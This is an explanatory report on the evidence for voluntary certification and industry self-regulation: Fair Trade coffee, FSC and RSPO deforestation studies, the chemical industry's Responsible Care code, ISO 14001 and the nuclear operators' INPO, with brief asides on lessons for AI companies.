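### Who gained in Costa Rica

Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, studied every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. Mills buy coffee cherries from farmers, remove the pulp and sell the dried beans, and many belong to cooperatives. Comparing certified mills with the rest would be misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. In interviews, cooperatives often said they had turned to Fair Trade when they had difficulty selling their coffee otherwise. This would make certification look less useful than it is, unlike the usual selection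 problem, in which the best producers join.

The researchers therefore followed each mill over time. They found that certified mills had higher prices and revenues in years when the market price was below the minimum, and that certified mills were less likely to close. But for each cent by which the Fair Trade price exceeded the ordinary price, the average certified mill received only 0.11 cents more. This implies that mills sold about 11 per cent of their eligible coffee as Fair Trade, an even lower share than in Guatemala.

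To see who received the money, the researchers combined the mill records with household surveys from 2001 to 2009. They compared incomes in districts where certified mills handled larger or smaller shares of the exports.

| Group | Share of coffee workforce | Effect on average income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners | 33% | +2.2% |
| Unskilled workers, such as pickers | 61% | no detectable effect |
| Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell coffee | 6% | −2.6% |

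These effects compare a district with the average level of certification to one with none. They cover all farm owners, including those who never joined, so members probably gained more than 2.2 per cent. About a tenth of the owners' gain came from intermediaries, whose work the cooperatives had taken over. Intermediaries earned about 40 per cent more than farm owners, so the scheme narrowed the gap between the two groups. It brought no measurable benefit to the pickers, who were the poorest.

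The study found no benefit for neighbours who worked outside coffee. It also found no gain in school enrolment, although Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the Premium on schools and scholarships. Intermediaries' children became 7.3 percentage points less likely to attend high school. These are short-term effects, and years of steadier contracts might do more.

Studies in other countries have found similar results for wages. Dragusanu and colleagues cite one from Oaxaca, Mexico, where certified farms sold their coffee for 130 per cent more than conventional farms but paid their workers only 7 per cent more. Research in Nicaragua found that farmers received higher prices while their hired workers still earned the minimum wage. Research in Uganda and Ethiopia found no wage gain from Fairtrade. The evidence on farmers' prices is more mixed, with gains in Nicaragua and southern Mexico but none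 in Peru. Most of these studies are small and compare farms at a single point in time, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the label from differences between the farms.

Even a reliable gain of a few per cent would leave many farmers very poor. In Uganda the average coffee farmer earned $88 in 2023, while the estimated living income was $4,675, according to Luna and Trottier-Michaud.

### Big brands and rival labels

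American sales of Fair Trade coffee were only about $58 million in 2000, according to *Fair Trade in Coffee* (2002). By the end of the decade, Starbucks, Dunkin' Donuts, McDonald's, Walmart and Costco all stocked it. A crash in coffee prices had helped to bring large companies in. When governments failed to agree on reforms, the industry turned to voluntary schemes, and big brands also started their own programmes, according to Fresh Cup's *Twenty Years of the Coffee Barometer*.

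Companies that stocked some Fairtrade coffee did not have to buy all their coffee that way, and they soon had other labels to choose from. In 2023 the 4C scheme certified 1.83 million tonnes of coffee, Rainforest Alliance 1.78 million, Fairtrade 0.58 million and organic schemes 0.53 million, according to Luna and Trottier-Michaud. Some coffee holds several certificates, so these figures overlap. Together the schemes covered between 24 and 42 per cent of world production, but cooperatives and farms sold only about 51 per cent of that coffee as certified. The surplus of certified coffee therefore extends beyond Fairtrade, though Fairtrade's is extreme.

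The company programmes grew even faster. Some of the largest roasters together bought about 3.4 million tonnes of coffee in 2024, 62.7 per cent of it under an outside label or a company's own programme, up from 39 per cent in 2020. Starbucks reports that nearly 100 per cent of its coffee meets its own C.A.F.E. Practices. Luna and Trottier-Michaud class company programmes as second-party checks because the buyer owns the scheme. They warn that the companies report much of the data themselves and define "responsible" differently.

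Fairtrade International describes its scheme as the only voluntary one that sets a minimum price. A roaster can therefore claim that all its coffee is sustainable without guaranteeing any farmer a minimum price. In the Netherlands, a chicken label spread to most of the market because the big chains all required it. Coffee roasters, by contrast, spread their purchases among several labels, and many chose those with the fewest obligations on price.

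Competition also restrains Fairtrade's own standard. When Fairtrade International raised its minimum price in 2026, it left the Premium unchanged, partly to avoid risking its sales volumes. A critic quoted in FoodNavigator's *Are global coffee sustainability strategies falling short?* (2026) says of coffee labels in general that "scale came at the cost of ambition". Fairtrade International agrees that voluntary schemes alone cannot fix the industry, and supports new European laws. One of these, which applies to large companies from 30 December 2026, bars coffee grown on recently deforested land but does not regulate its price.

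### The 2011 split

Fair Trade USA, which ran the label in the United States, left the international system at the end of 2011. It said it wanted to "extend the benefits of Fair Trade to millions more farmers and workers". In coffee, this meant admitting large estates with hired workers, as well as small farmers outside cooperatives. American shoppers can now find two similar marks with different owners and entry rules.

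Critics thought this diluted the label. An estate can supply a big brand with large, uniform batches, so it may take sales from the cooperatives that the label was meant to help. A new label owner can also compete by asking less of buyers. Coffee producers have criticised Fair Trade USA over its prices, according to Ingredients Network. Kyle Freund, a former Fairtrade International employee, accused Fair Trade USA of giving in to companies and roasters.

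The two organisations' prices support part of this criticism. Fair Trade USA kept the same price rules when it left. In October 2026 it announced a minimum of $2.00 a pound for washed Arabica, the same as Fairtrade International's, but it applies to contracts signed from 1 February 2027, two months later than Fairtrade International's (Fair Trade USA, 2026). Fair Trade USA's extra payment for organic coffee is 30 cents a pound, against 40 cents at Fairtrade International. About 65 per cent of the coffee sold under the international label is organic, so a buyer who switched could save 10 cents a pound on many of its purchases. Still, the cheaper label matched the stricter label's higher minimum within months, so competition has not pushed the minimum price down.

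The strongest argument for the split concerns hired workers. The cooperative rule leaves out people who work on large estates, and the pickers in Costa Rica, who made up most of the coffee workforce, gained nothing from a scheme built around farm owners. But the African research gives little reason to expect that admitting estates will raise wages.

Whether the split helped farmers depends mainly on whether it brought in new buyers. In the invented example, adding estates to the 100 cooperatives would divide the same million pounds among more sellers, and everyone would lose money. If the estates persuaded a large brand to buy another million pounds, they could gain without taking sales from the cooperatives. The number of farmers and workers that Fair Trade USA has admitted doesn't show whether farmers gained, because a certified farm may sell very little on Fair Trade terms. Answering the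 question would require figures for how much more coffee American companies bought on those terms because of the split, and from whom.

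## Certified forests and palm oil: who joins and what changes

Certification's effect on deforestation is easier to study than Fairtrade's effect on farmers, which researchers have to piece together from sales records and household surveys, because satellites photograph both certified and uncertified land every year. Two large schemes, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) for wood and paper and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), set rules on clearing land. Satellite studies have found that certification slowed clearing on Indonesian palm oil plantations that had little forest left, but have detected no effect in Mexican forests.

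### How much the schemes cover

Governments at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation, and FSC began the next year as a voluntary substitute. By the end of 2025 its certificates covered 171.4 million hectares, according to FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is about 4.2 per cent of the world's forest, which Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* puts at 4.06 billion hectares. FSC's share of forest managed for timber must be higher, since much of the world's forest is not commercially managed. A rival scheme, PEFC, covers more than 7 per cent of all forest, and some forests hold both certificates.

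RSPO has brought together palm oil growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups since 2004. Its certified growers may not clear primary forest or land of "high conservation value", a category that FSC devised in 1999. Since late 2018 they have also had to spare forests that store a lot of carbon. Certified plantations produced 16.2 million tonnes of oil in 2024, or 20.1 per cent of the world total, according to RSPO. The share was already 18 per cent in RSPO's *Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil Impacts Report 2014* (2014), so it has hardly changed in ten years. RSPO's members grow 39 per cent of the world's palm oil but have certified only about half of what they grow.

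Buyers took 10.1 million tonnes as certified in 2024, about 62 per cent of what certified plantations produced and far above Fairtrade coffee's 27 per cent. RSPO's *Updated CSPO and CSPKO production and sales data* reports that, as of September 2021, growers had sold 64 per cent of their certified oil under the RSPO name and 25 per cent under other schemes, leaving about 11 per cent sold as ordinary oil. RSPO's *Certified sustainable palm oil market share signals potential for 40* (2026) gives 16.2 million tonnes as the amount "sold" in 2025, but that equals the previous year's production and probably refers to production rather than sales.

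### Separating a scheme's effect from selection

Suppose a plantation cleared 10 per cent of its remaining forest each year before it was certified and 5 per cent a year afterwards. If clearing also slowed elsewhere, certification did not cause the whole 5-point drop. Researchers therefore look for an uncertified plantation that had a similar amount of forest, similar soil and a similar record of clearing beforehand. If its rate fell from 10 to 7 per cent over the same years, certification accounts for 2 of the 5 points. Economists call finding a similar plantation "matching" and comparing the two changes "difference-in-differences".

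No two plantations are alike in every way, so researchers often reduce their characteristics to a single number, the propensity score. This is the estimated probability that a plantation would join the scheme, given its size, location, forest and so on. Researchers can then compare a certified plantation that had a 30 per cent chance of joining with uncertified ones that had about the same chance.

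Matching controls only for differences that researchers can measure. Comparing changes over time also removes lasting differences that nobody measured, such as having a careful manager who would have cleared less in both periods. If a new owner stops clearing and applies for a certificate in the same year, neither method can separate the certificate's effect from the owner's. Comparing members with non-members also understates the effect of a scheme whose benefits spread to non-members, as with the egg farms, and overstates the effect of one that pushes clearing onto uncertified land.

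### Palm oil plantations in Indonesia

Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, used both methods on satellite data for 2001 to 2015. They studied 2,331 plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. They counted 163 as certified because the plantation's mill had a certificate or had formally announced that it would seek one. Indonesia had no RSPO certificates until 2009, but the certified and uncertified plantations already differed greatly in 2000.

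| | Certified by 2017 | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations | 163 | 2,168 |
| Share of land under forest, 2000 | 12% | 36% |
| Share of land under primary forest, 2000 | 4% | 24% |
| Share of land planted with oil palm, 2000 | 40% | 6.5% |
| Forest of 2000 lost by 2015 | 84% | 38% |

Certified plantations did about 97 per cent of the clearing in the last row before they applied for certification, so that row is not evidence that certification caused harm. Carlson and colleagues matched certified and uncertified plantations on their forest, their clearing up to 2008 and other features. They estimated that certification cut the rate at which plantations cleared their remaining forest by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 per cent a year.

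The effect was strongest in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where it reached 40 per cent. The study detected no effect in Sumatra, where certified plantations were only 1.4 per cent forest when they applied. It also found no effect on peatland clearing, although the sample was small. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but the difference began years before certification. The main result counts only land with more than 90 per cent tree cover as forest, and it loses statistical significance under looser definitions.

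The cut of one third saved only a small area of forest. Certified plantations lost 91 square kilometres of forest after applying and, by the study's estimate, would have lost another 21 without the scheme. Even if the scheme had stopped all clearing on its members' land, it would have saved only about 112 square kilometres. Plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra lost about 23,900 square kilometres between 2000 and 2015, though much of that loss came before the first certificate. By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1 per cent of the forest left inside Indonesia's oil palm plantations. Most members had little forest left to clear, like the egg farms that had no cages to remove.

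Several rules and company practices produced this pattern. A plantation needs a working mill before it can be certified, and companies usually certify their oldest plantations first. Growers with newer land face extra assessments and may owe compensation for past clearing. Indonesian law also requires companies to cultivate all the arable land they lease, including forest, which gives companies that want to follow RSPO's rules a reason to avoid forested land. Some of the bias may fade as members certify their remaining plantations. But companies with the most forest stand to lose the most by joining, and no price premium compensates them for keeping it.

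Companies may also have cleared forest early because they expected to join. When Carlson and colleagues matched plantations using only the years up to 2003, before RSPO existed, they found that certified plantations had cleared 36 per cent more forest than their matches four to eight years before certification. After certification they cleared 20 per cent less, a difference that could be due to chance. The early clearing may have been companies finishing their planting before they applied. If companies were instead rushing to clear land before the rules applied, the scheme saved less forest than the main estimate suggests, or none.

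The study covers the years before 2018, when RSPO tightened its standard. Until then, members could still clear logged and degraded forest. Carlson told Mongabay that the findings were no reason to abandon RSPO, but that its standard at the time was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation (*Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much*, 2017).

### Community forests in Mexico

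Mexico is a different test of FSC because communities own most of its forests and manage them for timber. In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) followed 3,010 forest properties from 2001 to 2012, of which 64 held an FSC certificate at some point. They matched each certified property with the four uncertified ones in its region with the closest propensity scores, then compared each property with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all properties in a given year.

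Selection was strong here too, but took a different form. On average, the certified properties were about six times as large as the others, farther from cities and in less populated areas. Communities owned 94 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. Early promoters had deliberately approached forests that were already well run. Owners in the north wanted access to European buyers, while government agencies and foreign donors offered incentives in the south, partly because the agencies lacked the staff to enforce forest law. About 100 properties had obtained certificates since 1996, but most had let them lapse, leaving 48 active at the time of the study.

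The study found no detectable effect on clearing. In the main comparisons, the estimates were of 18 to 33 per cent more clearing on certified land, but these differences were well within the range of chance. The researchers also found no effect when they looked separately at northern and southern Mexico, at forests where only selected trees are cut, or at the two years before certification. The 2018 journal version by Blackman and colleagues reports the same conclusion.

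This is weaker evidence that certification failed than it sounds. Owners cleared only about 0.1 per cent of their land a year with or without a certificate, so there was little clearing to prevent. Judging by the study's standard errors, the matched comparison is consistent with anything from roughly a quarter less clearing to 80 per cent more, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Some certificates also covered only part of a property, while the satellite measure covered all of it. This dilutes any effect on the certified part, although it would also pick up any clearing that owners moved to the uncertified part.

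Besides clearing, FSC regulates matters such as workers' rights, relations with indigenous people, and how loggers treat rivers and soil. Inspectors' demands for corrections offer some evidence of what changes in these areas. Blackman and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than 1,000 such demands at 35 Mexican forests, which found that most concerned minor procedures. They also cite a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, which found that most had to make substantial changes on the ground. The second study is broader, but neither shows what the owners would have done without certification.

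### How often careful studies find an effect

By 2015 Blackman and colleagues had found only six quantitative studies of forest certification that tried to control for selection. Only one of these found less deforestation. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no reduction, and one in Sweden found that certified owners broke conservation rules as often as others. In Honduras, certified plots were managed with gentler methods but grew fewer new trees. A study in the Brazilian Amazon found minor effects, which it attributed to the best forests joining. Studies that did not control for selection were generally more favourable.

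*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) was the exception. It compared villages near certified and uncertified logging concessions in Kalimantan and found that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and air pollution by 31 per cent. But it also found more small gaps inside the forest, which can harm wildlife. Among studies of logging, timber plantations and coffee, Carlson and colleagues cite two that found reductions of 2 to 25 per cent and four that found none. The two counts may overlap, and together they provide little evidence for judging schemes that cover so much land.

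The most recent large study concerns company pledges instead of certificates. Many palm oil buyers have promised that none of their suppliers will clear forest, which is a broader promise than buying some certified oil. By 2020, companies with such pledges ran about 83 per cent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, traced plantations to the companies that owned the mills they supplied. Plantations linked to a pledge cut their clearing from 7.10 per cent a year in 2001–12 to 0.48 per cent in 2018–20, while those without one went from 7.12 to 0.62 per cent. They estimated that the pledges reduced clearing by 0.12 percentage points, an effect far too small to distinguish from zero.

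A company that looked only at its own suppliers would have seen forest clearing fall by more than 90% and could have concluded that its pledge worked. Stigler and colleagues attribute the decline to other causes, including low palm oil prices, government moratoria on new plantations, and the little forest left, which covered only about a tenth of either group's land by 2012. They also suggest that pledges could matter more if prices rise and clearing becomes attractive again.

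The study may underestimate the pledges' effect if growers outside them stopped clearing forest for fear of losing future customers. This is plausible because mills often change buyers, and a link between a refiner and a mill had only a 47 per cent chance of lasting from one year to the next. Comparisons with groups less likely to have felt this pressure either confirmed the result or were inconclusive.

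### Clearing elsewhere and buyers who do not ask

When one plantation leaves its forest standing, demand for palm oil stays the same, so somebody else may clear land to meet it. Stigler and colleagues report research finding that clearing on land outside Indonesia's official state forest offset the reductions from RSPO certification. Other effects near certified mills went in both directions, depending on how the government had zoned the land.

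RSPO also lets member companies certify their plantations one at a time, on a schedule each company proposes. Only 34 of the 59 member companies in Carlson and colleagues' data had certified any plantation. A grower could sell certified oil from old plantations to European customers and uncertified oil from newer ones to everyone else, although none of these studies measures how many do.

This is possible because demand for certified oil is concentrated in a few regions. In 2024 more than 90 per cent of the palm oil used in Europe (excluding biofuel) and North America was certified, compared with 11.7 per cent in China. Dutch food companies used 83.5 per cent certified palm oil that year, and the uncertified oil went mainly into products exported outside Europe, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Share of sustainable palm oil rises to 83.5 percent*. RSPO's members process about three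 quarters of the world's palm oil, but only 13 per cent of the palm oil consumed worldwide is certified, because refiners mostly supply what their customers request.

With Western buyers nearly at their limit, growth depends on countries like China. Certified growers already produce about 6 million tonnes a year more than buyers take as RSPO oil, which is more than China's entire consumption of about 4.7 million. The existing surplus could therefore meet most new demand from China, with few more plantations needing to join. RSPO is trying to raise demand through its members. From 2026 its purchasing targets apply to every processing, manufacturing or retail business that a non-grower member owns, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *RSPO Tightens 2026 Shared Responsibility Rules to Accelerate CSPO Adoption* (2026). The targets do not apply to companies that never joined.

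Small farmers feel the shortage of buyers most. Companies can support them by buying credits, which pay certified farmers without delivering any oil to the buyer. RSPO's *Impact Update 2025* (2025) says the number of farmer groups selling credits rose from 85 in 2023 to 116 in 2024, while the average income per group fell from $82,619 to $56,498. Total sales therefore fell from about $7.0 million to $6.5 million, so more groups shared less money, as in Fairtrade coffee. In November 2025, the head of an Indonesian smallholders' union said the credit market had "practically stopped functioning" for many members, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *FONAP and SPKS Raise Concerns Over Slumping Credit Market for Certified Smallholders* (2025). RSPO reports that total sales recovered to $7.9 million in 2025. Both accounts could be true if some groups sold a lot and others sold nothing.

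### The case for the schemes

RSPO's defenders can point first to land that never became plantation. Since 2015 its members have proposed new planting on about 501,000 hectares, and RSPO has approved 239,000 of them. RSPO says its members set aside the other 262,000 hectares, which is more than 100 times the 21 square kilometres (2,100 hectares) in Carlson and colleagues' estimate. But companies might never have planted some of this land anyway, and nobody has compared it with similar land outside the scheme. The same problems apply to the 551,637 hectares that members protect, according to RSPO's 2026 figures, and that total rose partly because RSPO now counts more kinds of land.

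The schemes also produce information that the industry used to keep to itself. RSPO publishes audit reports with maps of its certified plantations, and Carlson and colleagues could not have done their study as well without these maps. They say this is more open than is normal in Indonesian palm oil, although growers need not publish the boundaries of the areas they promise to protect, so outsiders cannot check those areas with satellite images.

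Tracing the oil itself is harder. Of the 524 certified mills in 2024, 328 used only a system called mass balance, which lets companies mix certified and ordinary oil as long as they track how much they can sell as certified. A shopper who buys a mass-balance product pays for certified production, but the oil in it may not be certified. Another 146 mills kept their certified oil separate, which gives a stronger guarantee, and 50 did both.

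Members also answer to a complaints panel that hears cases against growers, and they must compensate for land they cleared after November 2005 without a conservation assessment. RSPO had approved 356 compensation plans by the end of 2024, covering nearly 140,000 hectares. Growers outside RSPO face no such requirement. Compensation comes after the forest has gone, but the requirement may discourage new clearing, at least among companies that intend to remain members.

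Regulators are also starting to use certification. The European Union's deforestation regulation covers palm oil as well as coffee, and the Netherlands has accepted RSPO as a private control system under it. Stigler and colleagues expect most industrial palm oil from Indonesian concessions to pass the EU's test, because companies cleared the land well before the 2020 cut-off date. They warn that companies selling to Europe may use fewer suppliers to make checking easier, which could cause small farmers to lose their buyers.

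## Responsible Care: a safety code written by the chemical industry

The American chemical industry wrote its safety code, Responsible Care, by itself in 1989 and did not require outside audits until 2005. Palm oil growers, by contrast, write RSPO's rules with retailers, banks and campaign groups, and outside auditors check their plantations. Studies have found that Responsible Care's members polluted at least as much as comparable companies, and that the audits made no measurable difference. But the code may have prevented accidents, and it seems to have protected the industry's reputation.

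### What members promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

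The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as emergency planning, pollution and worker safety. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

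Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had expelled none. Instead, it offered help to slow members, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish each other, which would constrain AI companies that set up their own standards body.

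### How one company's accident harms the others

A vice-president of Dow Chemical said companies had learned from Bhopal that they could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from a competitor's accident. After the disaster, for example, some insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public.

When companies share a reputation, each benefits from the others' safety efforts but can save money by neglecting its own. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and an accident at any one of them costs each of the ten $10 million. Better safety equipment costs a company $3 million a year and lowers its yearly risk of an accident by ten percentage points. On average, this prevents $10 million a year in accident losses across the industry but saves the company that bought the equipment only $1 million, so no company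 buys it on its own.

If all ten bought it, each would pay $3 million and save $10 million. But any one company could then drop the equipment, saving $3 million and adding only $1 million to its own expected losses. Companies will keep to a code that calls for the equipment only if breaking it costs them more than the $2 million they gain. In reality, the company that has the accident usually loses more than the others, which narrows the gap between private and shared losses but does not close it.

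In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured this problem in share prices. They studied 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and followed the shares of 735 companies for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, the average accident took about 0.3 per cent off the value of other companies in the same branch of the industry. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it took off about 1.1 per cent, roughly the same as the average loss of 1 per cent for the companies responsible for accidents over the whole period.

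After the code began, an accident at one company caused negligible losses to others. The losses shrank because accidents at member companies now did less damage to the rest of the industry. Members got no more protection than non-members, so a company could stay out and still benefit. Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal explained little of the change, which suggests that it did not happen mainly because people were forgetting the disaster.

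They think the code worked by giving the public information. Companies opened their plants to visitors, and the association spent millions on advertising and coordinated the response to accidents. The industry could therefore repair its reputation without becoming cleaner. King and Lenox see this as a basic weakness of such codes, because fishermen who overfish run out of fish, whereas a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them.

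### Who joined, and how much they polluted

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for a plant of its size making similar products.

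In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. They tended to be large and well known, with most of their business in chemicals, which fits the idea that companies with the most reputation to lose have the most reason to join. They were also dirtier than other companies of their size and type, a sign of adverse selection, where the less trustworthy firms are the most eager to hold a mark. The egg farms and palm oil plantations that joined their schemes were often close to the standard already, but a dirty chemical company could join Responsible Care without showing that it met any standard.

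The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members did not lead the improvement. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. When King and Lenox compared companies' emissions relative to their size and products, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies, so it is better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it caused harm.

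The code may have helped by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. The study cannot rule out this spillover argument. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Lenox told the student newspaper Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

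Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to deal with selection more directly. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join to learn from others, which would make the code look worse than it is. The researchers therefore looked for instrumental variables, which are influences that affect whether a company joins but not how much a given plant pollutes. For example, local pressure might force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere pollute less than other Louisiana plants, the code is a likely reason.

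An early draft of the study covered 2,735 plants and found no clear effect. Members' plants released between 2 per cent less and 12 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals about four years of cuts.

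The difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the increase depends heavily on the data and method. The method would also give biased results if Dow took cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana, but that would tend to make members look better, so it is unlikely to explain why they look worse. Neither version provides evidence that the code reduced pollution on average.

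Pollution could rise because membership makes it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A member company can show regulators, campaigners and courts that it follows accepted practice, so it faces less pressure to improve. In the draft, membership appeared to raise pollution most at the cleaner plants, and it clearly lowered pollution at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

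### Evidence that the code prevented accidents

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again used instrumental variables. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If the accident rate without the code was the same in both calculations, that is a reduction of about 15 per cent.

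The range of 15 to 69 per cent is very wide, but even a reduction at the lower end would avoid $180 million in losses a year. A voluntary code may also reduce accidents more easily than pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and lowers its share price, so managers have reason to follow good safety advice without being forced. Routine pollution, by contrast, mostly harms the neighbours.

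### Outside auditors from 2005

In 1996 the association offered members a voluntary review by their peers. In 2002 it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that government rules covered 13 per cent of the code's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002, so members could claim less and less credit for following it. The new system started in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

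Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. Because they are certifying its management system, they check its procedures and set no limit on its emissions. AI companies can also get this kind of certificate.

The published version of the same study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

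The audits may still have helped. The data end three years after the deadline, so the studies would miss any slow improvement, and if the code had already prevented many accidents, the auditors had less left to improve. But the studies weaken the belief that the original code lacked only an outside check. King was more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He wrote that the industry had responded constructively to his research by adding outside verification and a way of disciplining members, and he cited evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. However, that evidence comes from an article published in 2005, the year the new system began, so it cannot measure the effect of the audits.

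### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

Members of Responsible Care can get one certificate that covers both the code and the environmental standard ISO 14001. That standard requires a system designed to help the company work towards obeying the law, but *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out that it does not require the company to comply.

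Even so, in a study of nearly 3,700 plants regulated under the US Clean Air Act, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified plants complied with the law better than they would have without the certificate. The result held after they allowed for each plant's past record and for the possibility that better-run plants choose to certify. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 large sources of air pollution and found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than others. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and punishment.

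However, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance. Vidovic and colleagues discount several of the early favourable studies because they relied on questionnaires, probably answered by the managers who had chosen to certify. They regard Potoski and Prakash's work as among the most systematic because it follows certified and uncertified plants over time.

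Another problem is that heavy polluters may seek a certificate to calm the public and attract fewer government inspections (Nemati, 2019). If that works, a certified plant's clean record may partly reflect fewer inspections. Nemati adds that plants with very low pollution may have little left to cut, so an average over all plants can hide large differences between them. Potoski and Prakash (2014) found in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the effect of certification also varies between countries, depending on how strict their environmental laws are.

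Certification seems to have worked better under ISO 14001 than under Responsible Care, even though the auditors check much the same things. It is unclear why, but one likely reason is that the two programs had different audiences. Barnett and King cite evidence that ISO's management standards help companies prove themselves to their customers, who can switch suppliers. Responsible Care was aimed at the general public, which rarely buys directly from chemical plants. Companies also chose ISO 14001 individually, whereas the association imposed its audits on all its members, including those that had joined for the lobbying.

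### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

American nuclear power companies faced an extreme form of the shared-reputation problem after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Almost thirty years later, regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant. After the accident, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and assesses how safely they are run. Its first chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", according to Barnett and King.

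Under the federal Price–Anderson Act, every nuclear operator must also help pay for an accident at another operator's plant if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance. When a chemical company has an accident, its competitors lose an uncertain amount of goodwill rather than having to make a direct payment.

Most importantly, INPO had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By 2000 INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

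| Scheme | Who checks | What a failing member risks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Outside auditors | Discipline by the association |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Losing the certificate, and perhaps customers |
| INPO | The industry's own inspectors | A report to a regulator that can close the plant |

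INPO's inspectors work for the industry, so they are less independent than the auditors under Responsible Care, but their findings can have far worse consequences for a company. Regulators also oversee chemical plants, but they enforce the law, not the association's code. King and Lenox conclude that a code probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to punish it. *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care for the Australian Institute of Criminology, similarly suggested that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free-riding minority to comply too.

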